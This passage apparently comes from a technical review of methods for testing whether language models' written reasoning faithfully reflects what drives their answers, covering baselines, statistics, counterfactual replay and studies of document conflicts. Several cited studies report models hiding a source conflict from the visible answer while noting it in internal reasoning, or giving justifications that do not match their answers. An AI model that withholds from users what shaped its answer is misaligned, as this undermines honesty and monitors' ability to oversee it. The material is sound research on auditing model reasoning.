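Whatever the method of comparison, a score of 0.8 can only be interpreted against a baseline, which the researcher can get by generating ten more chains from the *unchanged* context. If 8 of those match the original, then 8 matches out of 10 after the edit are no sign that the edit did anything, because the chains vary that much without it. If all ten match without the edit and only two match after it, the edit very probably changed the reasoning.

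The share of matches from the unchanged context is the same-context baseline. Bogdan and colleagues used a comparison of this kind to trace links between sentences. They took the share of continuations containing a given later sentence when an earlier one was kept, and subtracted the share when it was replaced. In a problem about page numbers, a sentence planning to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, which began that count, by 0.39. The equivalent for an edited context is:

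effect of the edit = same-context baseline − consistency score after the edit

The baseline has to use the same original chain, encoder, threshold and temperature as the test with the edit. An unusual original chain can hide the edit's effect. Suppose the model usually quotes the document, but in the one chain the researcher kept, it recalled Cervantes's life instead. Few new chains will match that chain, with or without the edit, so the difference in match rates will be small even if the edit changed every chain that quoted the document. Repeating the comparison with several original chains guards against this.

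The researcher can also use the baseline to set the threshold, by generating pairs of chains from unchanged contexts on a separate group of questions and choosing the threshold that, say, 90 per cent of the pairs reach. The score without an edit is then high enough for an edit to lower it. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, but the similarity measure will still miss any change that the encoder doesn't represent.

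The researcher also needs a floor, which is how often chains match when there is no reason for them to. Chains about unrelated questions provide one. Jeripity Venkata's average similarity of 0.14 for such pairs suggests that hardly any would reach 0.8. A more demanding floor uses questions of the same form, such as "In which country was the author of *Hamlet* born?", whose chains also go from book to author to birthplace. If 6 out of 10 of these chains match the *Don Quixote* original, a score of 0.8 after the edit comes mostly from the shared template.

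Comparing average similarities instead of applying a threshold avoids one arbitrary choice. In the example, the researcher would compare the average of 0.863 with the averages for the baseline and the floor. But Frias found that scores without a threshold were little better at distinguishing preserved meanings from reversed ones, with average gaps of less than 0.09 between the two groups.

### How many chains to generate

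Ten chains give only a rough estimate. Suppose 7 out of 10 match. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard range for the true share behind a count like this, runs from 0.40 to 0.89. With 70 out of 100 it runs from 0.60 to 0.78. For *k* matches among *n* chains, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the limits are:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Even a result of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true share of 0.72. The interval covers only sampling variation, with the threshold and encoder held fixed.

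Comparing two scores takes even more chains. Suppose 9 out of 10 chains match without the edit and 5 out of 10 match after it, a drop of 0.4. If the edit had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur about 14 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With 90 and 50 out of 100, a gap that large would almost never occur by chance.

Macar and colleagues argue that averaging over a handful of runs is not enough to support claims about causes, so they generate 100 continuations per sentence. Filtering then leaves fewer usable continuations. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten continuations begin with a sentence that really differs from the original. The changed-answer share in Zhao and colleagues' method has the same problem because it uses only the matching chains. If two out of ten chains match, the share can only be 0,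 0.5 or 1.

Macar and colleagues say the main limitation of resampling is the computing it requires. At 100 continuations per sentence, a chain of 144 sentences would need 14,400 continuations. The context test needs much less computing because it starts each chain from the beginning. Sampling 100 chains from each of four contexts (the original, a relevant edit, an irrelevant edit and a paraphrase) takes 400 chains per question.

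However, more chains from the same question provide no information about other questions. For example, if the true score is 1.0 for half of all questions and 0.4 for the other half, the average is 0.7. A researcher who generates 100 chains from a single question will find a score near 1.0 or near 0.4, with a narrow interval around it, and will miss the average by about 0.3. With the same total of 100 chains, 10 chains from each of 10 questions would typically give an error of about 0.10, and one chain from each of 100 questions an error of about 0.05.

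For a claim about a model in general, adding questions is therefore better than adding chains, although each question needs enough chains to show how much its own results vary. The confidence interval should treat the question as the unit, for example by repeatedly drawing questions at random, each with all its chains, and recalculating the average. Young's interval for the second method is only 81.9 to 83.3 per cent because the calculation treats all 10,276 cases as independent, although they come from 498 questions and 12 models.

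### Replaying the same random choices

Fresh sampling shows how an edit changes the distribution of chains, but it can't show what a particular chain would have been if the document had read "Portugal". A strict counterfactual would change the context and hold the random choices fixed, whereas fresh sampling changes both.

The Gumbel-max trick makes this possible. The software adds a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the score of each possible next token and picks the token with the highest total. This selects tokens with the same probabilities as ordinary sampling, but all the randomness is in numbers that the software can save. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses this method to generate altered versions of student writing. It saves the random numbers, changes the target grade in the prompt and reuses the same numbers, which keeps the new text close to the old one.

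Suppose the next word must be "Spain" or "Portugal". Their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 with the original context, and 0.4 and 0.6 with the edited one. In the table, the same noise is added to the logarithms of both sets of probabilities.

| Run | Noise for Spain, Portugal | Totals with the original context | Totals with the edited context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.16, −0.70 | −0.72, −0.01 | Spain becomes Portugal |
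| 2 | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.64, −1.10 | 0.08, −0.41 | Spain stays Spain |

Replaying the noise shows that the edit would have changed the first run but not the second, whereas fresh sampling would show only that the share of "Spain" answers fell from 70 to 40 per cent.

If nobody saved the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to draw noise consistent with a text the model has already written. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the researcher should repeat the draw. Both approaches need the model's score for every possible token, which companies often don't supply for models they offer over the internet. The rounding differences described earlier can also alter a replay.

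The comparison is also weaker for long chains. Once the new chain contains an extra word, the noise saved for each later token falls on a different part of the sentence, and the two runs may have little in common after that. Other ways of representing the same random choices could also pair the runs differently. Fresh samples with a same-context baseline are enough for most audits, as long as nobody claims they show what one particular chain would have become.

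### What to report

A reader can check and interpret a consistency score if the researcher reports:

- the encoder, its version, any further training and the longest text it can read
- the threshold, how and when the researcher chose it, and the scores at several others
- the similarity of every new chain to the original, with its key fact and final answer
- the same-context baseline and the floor, with the questions behind the floor
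- the results of a second method of comparison, including the full prompt if a model acted as judge
- the temperature, the number of original and new chains, and whether the random choices were fresh or replayed
- the number of questions, with intervals that treat each question as one unit

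## Experiments comparing reasoning when the answer changes

Jeripity Venkata led models to give opposite answers to the same question, then measured how much the two chains of thought differed. The two chains about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki come from this experiment. If cosine similarity can detect a change of decision, it should fall clearly in pairs like these.

### Getting opposite answers from the same model

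The experiment used 200 questions from PopQA, a dataset of factual questions built from the online database Wikidata. Half were about subjects with very high Wikipedia page views and half about very obscure ones. Each question came with a document that gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as a real film director who was not the correct one. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini and Claude each ran both with and without internal reasoning, the text that some models write before the response the user sees. The paper counts these settings as separate models, for a total of eight.

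The comparison of chains covered only the obscure subjects and used two prompts. The conversation prompt contained the question, the model's earlier answer, and then a message such as "I found a source that says the director is David Nutter." The own-knowledge prompt put the question and the same claim in a single message. It warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to answer from its own knowledge.

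Instructions of this kind have a large effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, by the same author, five models gave the document's false answer almost every time when told to use only the document. When they were told to use their own knowledge, with the document still in view, the rate fell to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5 and to 71 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

Software sorted the answers into those that followed the document, those that resisted it by giving the correct answer, and those that did neither. Jeripity Venkata left the last group, which included hedged and invented answers, out of the main analysis. With the conversation prompt, this group accounted for 22 to 51 per cent of responses about obscure subjects, depending on the model. Leaving out this group left 71 pairs in which a model followed the document under one prompt and resisted it under the other, and about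 290 in which it made the same choice under both.

Before comparing the chains, Jeripity Venkata deleted phrases that referred to the conversation ("you mentioned"), the document ("the document says") or the model's own knowledge ("based on my knowledge"). The two prompts tend to produce different phrases of this kind, which could make two chains look different even if their arguments were the same. A small general-purpose encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, then turned each chain into a vector.

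### How similar the chains were

| Pairs of chains by the same model | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Unrelated questions | 0.140 |
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |

Jeripity Venkata summarises this by saying that opposite-answer pairs keep 96 per cent of the similarity of same-answer pairs (0.784/0.817). A shared topic and shared names probably account for most of the similarity in both groups, so this doesn't mean that 96 per cent of the reasoning was the same.

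The difference between 0.784 and 0.817 is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.010). Scores on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, also differed. But the difference is only about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random same-answer pair would score higher than a random opposite-answer pair about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

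A threshold near 0.8 would therefore separate the two groups badly. At least 23 of the 71 opposite-answer pairs would count as consistent, because they scored 0.85 or higher. Under the same rough assumption about the distribution, an estimated 43 per cent of opposite-answer pairs would reach 0.8, compared with 57 per cent of same-answer pairs.

The Seki pair is among the 23. Claude wrote both chains, accepting the document's claim that Seki was a politician when given the conversation prompt and rejecting it when given the own-knowledge prompt. The two chains have a similarity of 0.916, well above the average for chains that reached the same answer.

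### Differences between models

| Model | Opposite-answer pairs | Similarity compared with same-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | −0.132 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | −0.061 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | −0.057 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10 | −0.036 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with internal reasoning | 13 | −0.031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with internal reasoning | 7 | +0.026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | +0.030 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | +0.047 |

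Only GPT-4o showed a reliable drop, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.188 to −0.077. It accounts for about two-thirds of the overall difference, and the other models average a drop of about 0.01. Jeripity Venkata read five of GPT-4o's pairs. The model gave specific details, such as a birthplace in Hattfjelldal, Norway, with the conversation prompt, but wrote that it had no specific knowledge with the own-knowledge prompt.

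The other models have only 3 to 13 pairs each, too few to show that their reasoning stayed the same. The interval for DeepSeek V3, for example, runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.03, so a drop almost as large as GPT-4o's is possible.

In the opposite-answer pairs from DeepSeek R1 and the two models with internal reasoning switched on, the internal reasoning differed more than the reasoning stated in the user-facing response. The average similarity was 0.709 for the internal reasoning and 0.787 for the stated reasoning (p = 0.033). Jeripity Venkata suggests that the stated reasoning smooths over differences present in the internal reasoning. Nearly all of the gap came from Gemini, and Claude showed none.

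A simpler explanation is that internal reasoning is written more loosely and varies more from run to run, whether or not the answer changes. The paper doesn't report how similar internal reasoning is in same-answer pairs, which would settle this. It also doesn't report the length of the internal reasoning, and this encoder normally cuts off anything after 256 tokens.

### Is the argument only a display of knowledge?

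Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of a chain is a "knowledge display", which states what the model knows about the subject and hardly depends on the decision. The model adds a little wording about sources and confidence, which changes with the decision. The Seki chains fit this description well, since they give the same biography and differ mainly in how they treat the document.

However, the deleted phrases may have contained the reason for the decision. When a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, the model's answer has to follow one or the other, and its whole argument could be "the document says he is a politician, but I know him as an astronomer". Deleting phrases can even reverse a sentence's meaning. The published version of the chain that rejects the document includes "He is a politician, but this does not align with what I know". The software had presumably removed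 a phrase crediting the claim to the document, so the encoder received a sentence that both asserted and disputed the claim.

The paper doesn't report a comparison with the phrases left in, which would show how much they matter. That comparison would be reasonably fair, because the same-answer pairs come from the same two prompts and contain the same kinds of difference in wording. The encoder may also have missed differences that remained after the deletion, since changing a name or adding "not" can have little effect on cosine similarity.

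Repeating the same facts is also compatible with faithful reasoning. Two doctors can list the same symptoms in their notes and disagree about whether to believe a laboratory report. Seki's career is relevant whether the model accepts or rejects the claim about politics. To find out whether the biography influences the answer, a researcher would have to hold a chain fixed while changing the evidence.

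These numbers also don't predict the score after a relevant edit. The document contained the same false claim under both prompts. Only the instruction and whether the model saw its earlier answer changed, so there was little reason for the facts in the chain to change. In the *Don Quixote* test, the edit changes Spain to Portugal in the document, so a chain that relies on the document should contain a different fact.

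Jeripity Venkata advises people who monitor models to look at expressed confidence instead of the argument. On obscure subjects, the models' average confidence was 2.98 out of 5 when they followed the document and 4.42 when they resisted it. Whether the model had known the fact beforehand explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in the ratings. But Claude rated its confidence 4 in both Seki responses, so the rating would not have distinguished them either. The models also wrote their reasoning before the rating, so they may have chosen a number to suit the argument.

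### How often models mention the conflict

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) studied much of what Jeripity Venkata had deleted. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, they measured whether a model's response to the user mentions that a document conflicts with the model's own knowledge. One question describes an 18-year-old with a stab wound to the chest, and the correct next step is to drain the fluid around his heart. The conflicting document is an encyclopaedia-style article that a language model wrote, with references, and it recommends draining the space around the lungs instead.

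The researchers drew questions from psychology, economics and health, and from two existing sets of knowledge conflicts. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B, and kept only questions that each model answered correctly at least 80 per cent of the time without a document. Each model then received each question five times with the misleading document, and each time wrote a justification of two to four sentences before choosing an answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the justification explicitly marked a conflict with the document's central claim, and judged the internal reasoning separately.

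Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of responses flagged it. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged them least often. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts more often than any other model. All five models were much more likely to keep the correct answer when their justification mentioned the conflict.

Luo and colleagues call the most common failure "silent adoption", in which the model follows the document without noting any conflict. For example, a model that knows Cervantes was born in Spain might write, "The document gives his birthplace as Portugal, so the answer is Portugal." In "flagged adoption", the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. This was most visible in Gemini and Qwen.

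That chain may still be faithful. It attributes the answer to the document, and if the model's stored knowledge played no part, the chain omits nothing that influenced the answer. If the model weighed the two sources and the chain leaves that out, the chain is misleading. The text is the same in both cases, so counting silent adoptions is a useful measure of how much a model discloses to the user, but not of faithfulness.

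Luo and colleagues compared answers by whether the *justification* mentioned a conflict, so some adoptions that looked silent had been flagged in the internal reasoning. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen flagged conflicts substantially more often in their internal reasoning than in their justifications, and users who see only the final response would miss these warnings. Claude flagged conflicts far more often in the justification.

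Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, found a larger gap between internal reasoning and visible answers. Young searched 10,506 responses in which 12 models had followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4 per cent of them, keywords related to the hint appeared in the internal reasoning but not in the visible answer, while the reverse happened in 0.5 per cent. The rate of internal-only mentions ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the gap may come from length alone, because the internal reasoning often ran to thousands of tokens and the keywords included ordinary words like "source" and "pattern". Even so, a researcher running the context test on a reasoning model should decide in advance which of the two texts to compare, since they could give different scores.

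In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol for chest injuries. They also asked the five models directly how plausible each document was, from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already established). The share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all for documents rated 0 to about a quarter for documents rated 3. When a model gave a false document the highest rating, the document may have persuaded it, even though the model had answered the question correctly without the document.

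### Same answer, different reasoning

The answer can also stay the same while the reasoning changes. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that explanations can contradict each other even when the answers largely agree, so it compares the claims in chains that reach the same answer. Jeripity Venkata describes an experiment in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) as the mirror image of the Seki result.

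Jiang and colleagues edited the question instead of a document, and had each model give its answer before its reasoning. They inserted random tokens into the question, then used the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output, to find replacements for them that would disrupt the reasoning but preserve the answer. One question asked how many blue balloons Joan, Sally and Jessica have in total if they have 9, 5 and 2. DeepSeek-R1-7B answered 16, and its reasoning added the numbers correctly. With the fragment "amps-bal" inserted into the question, the model still answered 16, but its reasoning treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth child with 2 balloons and reached 18.

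The table shows results for questions the models had answered correctly before the edit, averaged over two sets of arithmetic problems and one set of common-sense questions.

| Model | Answer and reasoning still correct | Answer correct, reasoning wrong | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.1% | 13.7% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 11.9% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 38.6% | 11.3% | 50.1% |
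| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42.2% | 11.1% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% |

The edits sometimes produced correct answers with faulty reasoning, but they changed the answer at least twice as often. The figures in the middle column are also uncertain because GPT-3.5 Turbo, which judged the reasoning, agreed with human annotators only about 80 per cent of the time. Its mistakes could account for much of a rate near 10 per cent. Inserting random tokens without the search produced faulty reasoning in 10.0 per cent of Llama's cases on GSM8K, compared with 14.7 per cent for the full method.

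The experiment is also limited because the model writes its answer first. A model that has already written "16" can't have used the reasoning that follows to reach it. This order makes it easier to disrupt the reasoning alone, but the results may not apply when the reasoning is written before the answer, as in the context test.

In *MEDEQUALQA*, Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made an edit closer to an irrelevant one, changing only the patient's pronouns in medical questions. They compared GPT-4.1's reasoning across about 23,000 versions for each set of pronouns. The average cosine similarity between the paired reasoning was 0.84 to 0.86, but about 5 per cent of pairs fell below roughly 0.73. In samples from around that level, they found that the model sometimes treated a different symptom as decisive, reordered its steps or left out a procedure, even where the diagnosis stayed the same.

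Some of those changes may have been reasonable, because a pronoun can matter in medicine. Some of the unstable cases mentioned gestational age, where changing "she" to "he" makes the case very unusual. Ghosh and colleagues didn't compare repeated answers to an unchanged question, so we can't separate the effect of the pronouns from ordinary variation.

The same problem affects *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025), in which Ismailov and Asanova made up to ten successive edits to each of 50 programming problems. One problem asked for the number of segments in a piece of text, where a segment is an unbroken run of characters other than spaces. When they replaced "characters" with "phonemes", the sounds that make up speech, all six models still wrote a program that split the text at spaces. The models' explanations often changed much more than their programs. More than half of the explanations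 whose cosine similarity to the original had fallen to 0.70 or lower came with code that still passed the original tests.

Ismailov and Asanova treat this drift as "narrative noise" and attribute much of it to their first change, which replaced the function's descriptive name with a neutral one. After that change, the median similarity dropped from 1 to about 0.76. But the starting value is 1 because it compares the original explanation with itself. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so a second explanation of the unchanged problem would also have scored below 1. If it had typically scored 0.76, renaming the function would have had no measurable effect.

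## Keeping the chain fixed while the evidence changes

Resampling shows whether new evidence leads a model to write a different chain, but it can't show whether the chain affects the answer. Even if the chain and the answer both change to Portugal, the model may have taken the answer directly from the document. To find out, a researcher has to give the model a chain that disagrees with the document.

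### Early tests that edited the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, edited chains and left the questions unchanged. Their main model, with 175 billion parameters, answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. They then cut its chains short, added mistakes, reworded them or replaced them with rows of dots. In one algebra problem, 30 per cent of a fictional population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, which is 7.2 per cent of the population. When the chain gave 20 per cent instead of 24, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67 per cent.

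Having a chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent on three sets of school science questions. The effect of a chain on accuracy was a poor predictor of how much the answers depended on it. On a set of logic questions, chains raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the chain more than in any other dataset except algebra. Rows of dots didn't improve accuracy and rewording the chain barely changed it, which suggests that the benefit of a chain came from its content.

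These tests measure how much the answer depends on the chain, but they don't cover cases where the chain supports one answer and a new document supports another.

### Crossing two documents with two chains

Li and colleagues created this conflict using the verified pairs of HotpotQA and MuSiQue evidence described earlier. In the *Don Quixote* example, their method has three steps:

1. Prepare two versions of the document, one giving Spain as the birthplace and the other Portugal.
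2. Have the model write a chain from each version, and save both chains.
3. Combine each document with each chain and ask the model for an answer.

| | Chain concludes "Spain" | Chain concludes "Portugal" |
|---|---|---|
| **Document gives Spain** | Both support "Spain" | "Spain" follows the document, "Portugal" follows the chain |
| **Document gives Portugal** | "Portugal" follows the document, "Spain" follows the chain | Both support "Portugal" |

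The two combinations in which the sources agree measure accuracy, and the other two show which source the answer follows.

One of the two conflicts is easier to interpret than the other. If the document gives Portugal and the chain concludes "Spain", an answer of "Spain" could come from the chain, from stored knowledge or from a clue left in the edited document. If the document gives Spain and the chain concludes "Portugal", an answer of "Portugal" almost certainly comes from the chain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro followed the chain in 54.4 per cent of conflicts of the first kind and 16.1 per cent of the second. Li and colleagues average the two rates in their main results but also report them separately.

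### Two ways to ask for the answer

The researchers asked for the answer in two ways. In **continuation**, they repeated the original prompt with the current document, inserted the saved chain where the model normally writes its thinking, and closed that part of the output. The model then wrote a short answer. In a **separate call**, they turned thinking off and sent a new message containing the question, the chain and the document, in that order, so the chain was part of the user's message, like a set of notes.

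In one example, Gemma4-E4B wrote a chain from a document that gave a false birthplace for the comedian Jimmy Fallon, then received the original document. Under continuation it repeated the false birthplace, but in a separate call it gave the one in the original document.

The table compares the two methods for three models. The chain's contribution is the accuracy when the chain and document agree, minus the accuracy when a placeholder replaces the chain.

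| Model and dataset | Chain's contribution, continuation | Chain's contribution, separate call | Follows the document in a conflict, continuation | Follows the document in a conflict, separate call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 points | 4.7 points | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
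| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

The separate call raised the share of answers that followed the document by 29.9 to 60.6 points. The chain's contribution differed by at most 4.7 points between the two methods and was not consistently larger under either.

The chain contributed little on HotpotQA partly because the questions were easy. Under continuation, gpt-oss-20b answered 92.0 per cent of them correctly without a chain, so a chain could add at most 8 points. Li and colleagues repeated the test with unrelated paragraphs in the context, which made the questions harder. The chain then added 14.7 points under continuation and 11.1 in a separate call. When the document conflicted with the chain, 15.3 per cent of answers followed the document under continuation and 71.0 per cent did in a separate call, so the large gap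 remained even when the chain had more to contribute.

A model can use a chain without deferring to it, just as a student can get a better mark by consulting their notes and still correct the notes when the textbook disagrees. A researcher who only deleted the chains would have seen little difference between the two methods.

Deleting the evidence can also understate how much a model uses it when answering. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removing the chain changed 23.9 per cent of answers, while removing all the documents changed only 6.9 per cent. Removing the documents probably made little difference because the chain already contained the facts the model needed. When a document contradicted the chain, the model followed the document 53.4 per cent of the time, even with unrelated paragraphs in the context.

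### Input order and the final line

The separate call puts the document last, while continuation puts the chain last. Li and colleagues tested whether this order matters by reversing it in the separate call. On HotpotQA, the share of answers following the document fell from 74.2 to 37.8 per cent for Gemma4-E4B and from 60.1 to 28.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. Across both datasets, reversing the order alone accounted for 60 to 91 per cent of the difference between the two methods for these models.

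For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell only from 78.0 to 70.8 per cent. Most of its difference came from moving the chain out of the model's thinking and changing the instruction, which the researchers did together. The models followed the document 3.2 to 7.7 percentage points more often when told that the chain was their own earlier reasoning, so this label did not make them defer to the chain more.

The researchers also tested which part of the chain matters. They gave two Qwen3 models the full set of documents, replaced the chain with different texts, and measured how often the answer exactly matched the correct one. These tests used continuation.

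| Text in place of the chain | Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own chain | 48.0% | 53.1% |
| Its final line only | 46.0% | 52.2% |
| Everything except the final line | 42.1% | 50.2% |
| Key sentences from the documents | 47.5% | 51.6% |
| A placeholder | 41.8% | 43.7% |
| A chain from another question | 7.2% | 8.7% |

The final line, which usually states the conclusion, helped almost as much as the whole chain. It is also the part most likely to be wrong after the evidence changes. For Qwen3-14B, the earlier lines helped nearly as much, possibly because they often named the answer too. A list of key sentences worked about as well as a chain, so the models may have used the chain mainly as a store of facts and conclusions.

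Giving Qwen3-4B a chain from another question lowered its accuracy from 41.8 to 7.2 per cent, although all the documents were still in the prompt. In another test, the researchers replaced the correct answer in a chain with the title of an unrelated paragraph. The Qwen3 models gave that title as their answer in 27.5 to 41.8 per cent of cases.

### Writing the reasoning again

Li and colleagues tried instructing the model to compare each step of the old chain with the evidence and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed. This had almost no effect with Qwen3-14B on HotpotQA. The model followed the chain in 73.6 per cent of conflicts, compared with 72.2 per cent under ordinary continuation.

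The model had little chance to carry out the check, because the old chain filled the space for its thinking and it had to answer immediately. When the researchers had it reason again, with the old chain included as notes that might be wrong, it followed the document in 86.6 per cent of conflicts, close to the 90.2 per cent accuracy of the chains it originally wrote from the same documents. Reasoning again roughly doubled the amount of text the model generated.

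For the same reason, good evidence helps more before a model writes its chain than afterwards. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0 per cent of MuSiQue questions correctly when the context included unrelated paragraphs. Removing those paragraphs after the model had written its chain raised accuracy to 39.5 per cent, and removing them beforehand raised it to 47.0 per cent.

The context test has the model write a new chain from the edited document, so it measures the model under favourable conditions. A model that changes both its chain and its answer to Portugal in that test might still answer Spain if it saw the edited document only after it had finished reasoning. This could happen to an agent that searches for more information partway through a task.

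A researcher who has run the context test already has the two documents and a chain from each, so the crossed test needs only a few more short answers. Changing only the order of the inputs moved the results by up to 36.6 points, so the report should include that order, the full prompt and where the chain appeared.

Li and colleagues' results may not extend to long chains or to chains that discuss both answers. Qwen3-14B's saved chains averaged only 68 tokens, and the filter described earlier had removed any that mentioned both answers. A chain that discusses both birthplaces might have less influence on the answer.

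### Inserting flawed reasoning

Li and colleagues reused the model's own chains, but in RFEval, Han and colleagues inserted reasoning that contained a deliberate mistake. The benchmark has 7,186 cases across seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and law. For each case, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible argument for a wrong answer. The model under test first solves the problem normally, then starts again with the flawed argument at the beginning of its thinking and continues from there.

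Another model reads both outputs and records the position taken in each part. The tested model passes if its outputs meet two conditions:

- **Stance consistency:** each part keeps the position of the part before it or explains what was wrong with that position. Both outputs have to meet this condition.
- **Causal influence:** the insertion changes the position taken in the model's reasoning, its answer or both.

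Han and colleagues count only cases where the inserted argument disagrees with the model's original reasoning, because a lack of change would be uninformative if the two agreed.

Suppose a model originally reasons that Cervantes was born in Spain, and the researcher inserts an argument that he was born in Portugal. The table applies the definitions to four possible responses.

| Reasoning after the insertion | Answer | Consistent? | Changed? | Result |
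|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts Portugal | Portugal | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Accepts Portugal | Spain, with no explanation | No | Yes | Fail |
| Returns to Spain without comment | Spain | No | No | Fail |
| Points out the mistake and returns to Spain | Spain | Yes | No | Fail |

The last result is odd, because the model has openly corrected a mistake. The formula gives this result because the model's position hasn't changed from the original. Yet Han and colleagues include a response called "self-correction" among their examples of faithful behaviour, so it is unclear how they scored cases like this. This uncertainty matters most for mathematics and programming, where they attribute more than half of the failures to a lack of causal influence.

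Across 12 open models, 49.7 per cent of the cases failed. Qwen3-32B passed most often, at 73.3 per cent, and Magistral-Small least often, at 26.1 per cent. Larger models did not always pass more often. The pass rate rose from 42.0 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 73.3 per cent for the 32-billion-parameter version, but fell from 32.1 per cent for gpt-oss-20b to 27.5 per cent for gpt-oss-120b.

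Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion. The gpt-oss models often immediately abandoned the inserted position without explaining why. Qwen and DeepSeek R1 models more often kept it in their reasoning, then switched in the explanation or answer. Without an insertion, Qwen3-32B was consistent in 99.1 per cent of its outputs, so a coherent chain is weak evidence of how a model will respond when its reasoning is challenged.

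Han and colleagues also tested two 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo and Olmo 3, after training on example responses and again after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. After reinforcement learning, the pass rate fell from 60.1 to 46.3 per cent for MiMo and from 61.4 to 50.9 per cent for Olmo 3. The researchers suggest that the rewards encourage correct answers and the right format without requiring the reasoning to be consistent with the answer.

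Pass rates were lowest for programming (24.2 per cent) and mathematics (28.1 per cent), and highest for law (70.2 per cent). Some of this difference may come from the inserted arguments. In a sample, human reviewers approved 13 of 20 arguments for programming and 15 of 20 for mathematics, compared with 98 of 100 for the other five tasks.

Where the inserted text appears can matter too. Outsiders usually can't write in a closed model's thinking, so Han and colleagues put the flawed argument in an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the model to continue. On mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 86.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 13.3 per cent. GPT-5.1 often criticised the argument as the user's reasoning, so its score partly measures whether it accepted the text as its own.

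### Edits with only one correct result

RFEval depends on a model to judge which position a passage takes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using tasks where a fixed rule turns the intermediate reasoning into an answer. In one task, a model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking each statement in a list true or false, and each true statement is worth a set number of points. If the researchers change an entry, the rule still gives only one correct total.

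Researchers kept the original input, edited the intermediate work and asked each of 12 models for a new answer. On three of the four tasks, answers matched the model's own work about 18 to 23 percentage points more often than they matched the work both before and after the edit.

The results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B, varied widely by task. When it predicted the output of short programs, its answer matched its record of the steps in 74 per cent of cases, but matched both before and after the edit in only 16 per cent. For the chemistry grades, the figures were 83 and 70 per cent. The model could work out a program's output directly from the code, but the grade depended on adding up the points in the list.

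This result is compatible with the finding that models under continuation usually kept the conclusion of an old chain, because the tasks differed. Li and colleagues used chains that already stated an answer, so the model could copy it. Somov and colleagues' models had to work out the consequence of an edit, which gave them more chances to make a mistake or return to the original input. When the models passed the edited work to a software tool that calculated the answer, the gap largely disappeared.

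*Evaluating the Causal Effect of Chain-of-Thought on Groundedness in Tool-Use Agents*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes a similar test for agents. The test keeps the evidence fixed and compares answers produced with the visible chain, an edited chain and no chain. It measures whether the evidence supports the final answer, so it could show whether the written steps help an agent stay within its evidence.

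*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) measured the effect on a robot's actions, using a model that reads an instruction and writes a chain before moving the robot. The researchers named the wrong object in either the instruction or the chain. When the instruction was wrong, a correct chain recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. When the instruction was right, an incorrect chain lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

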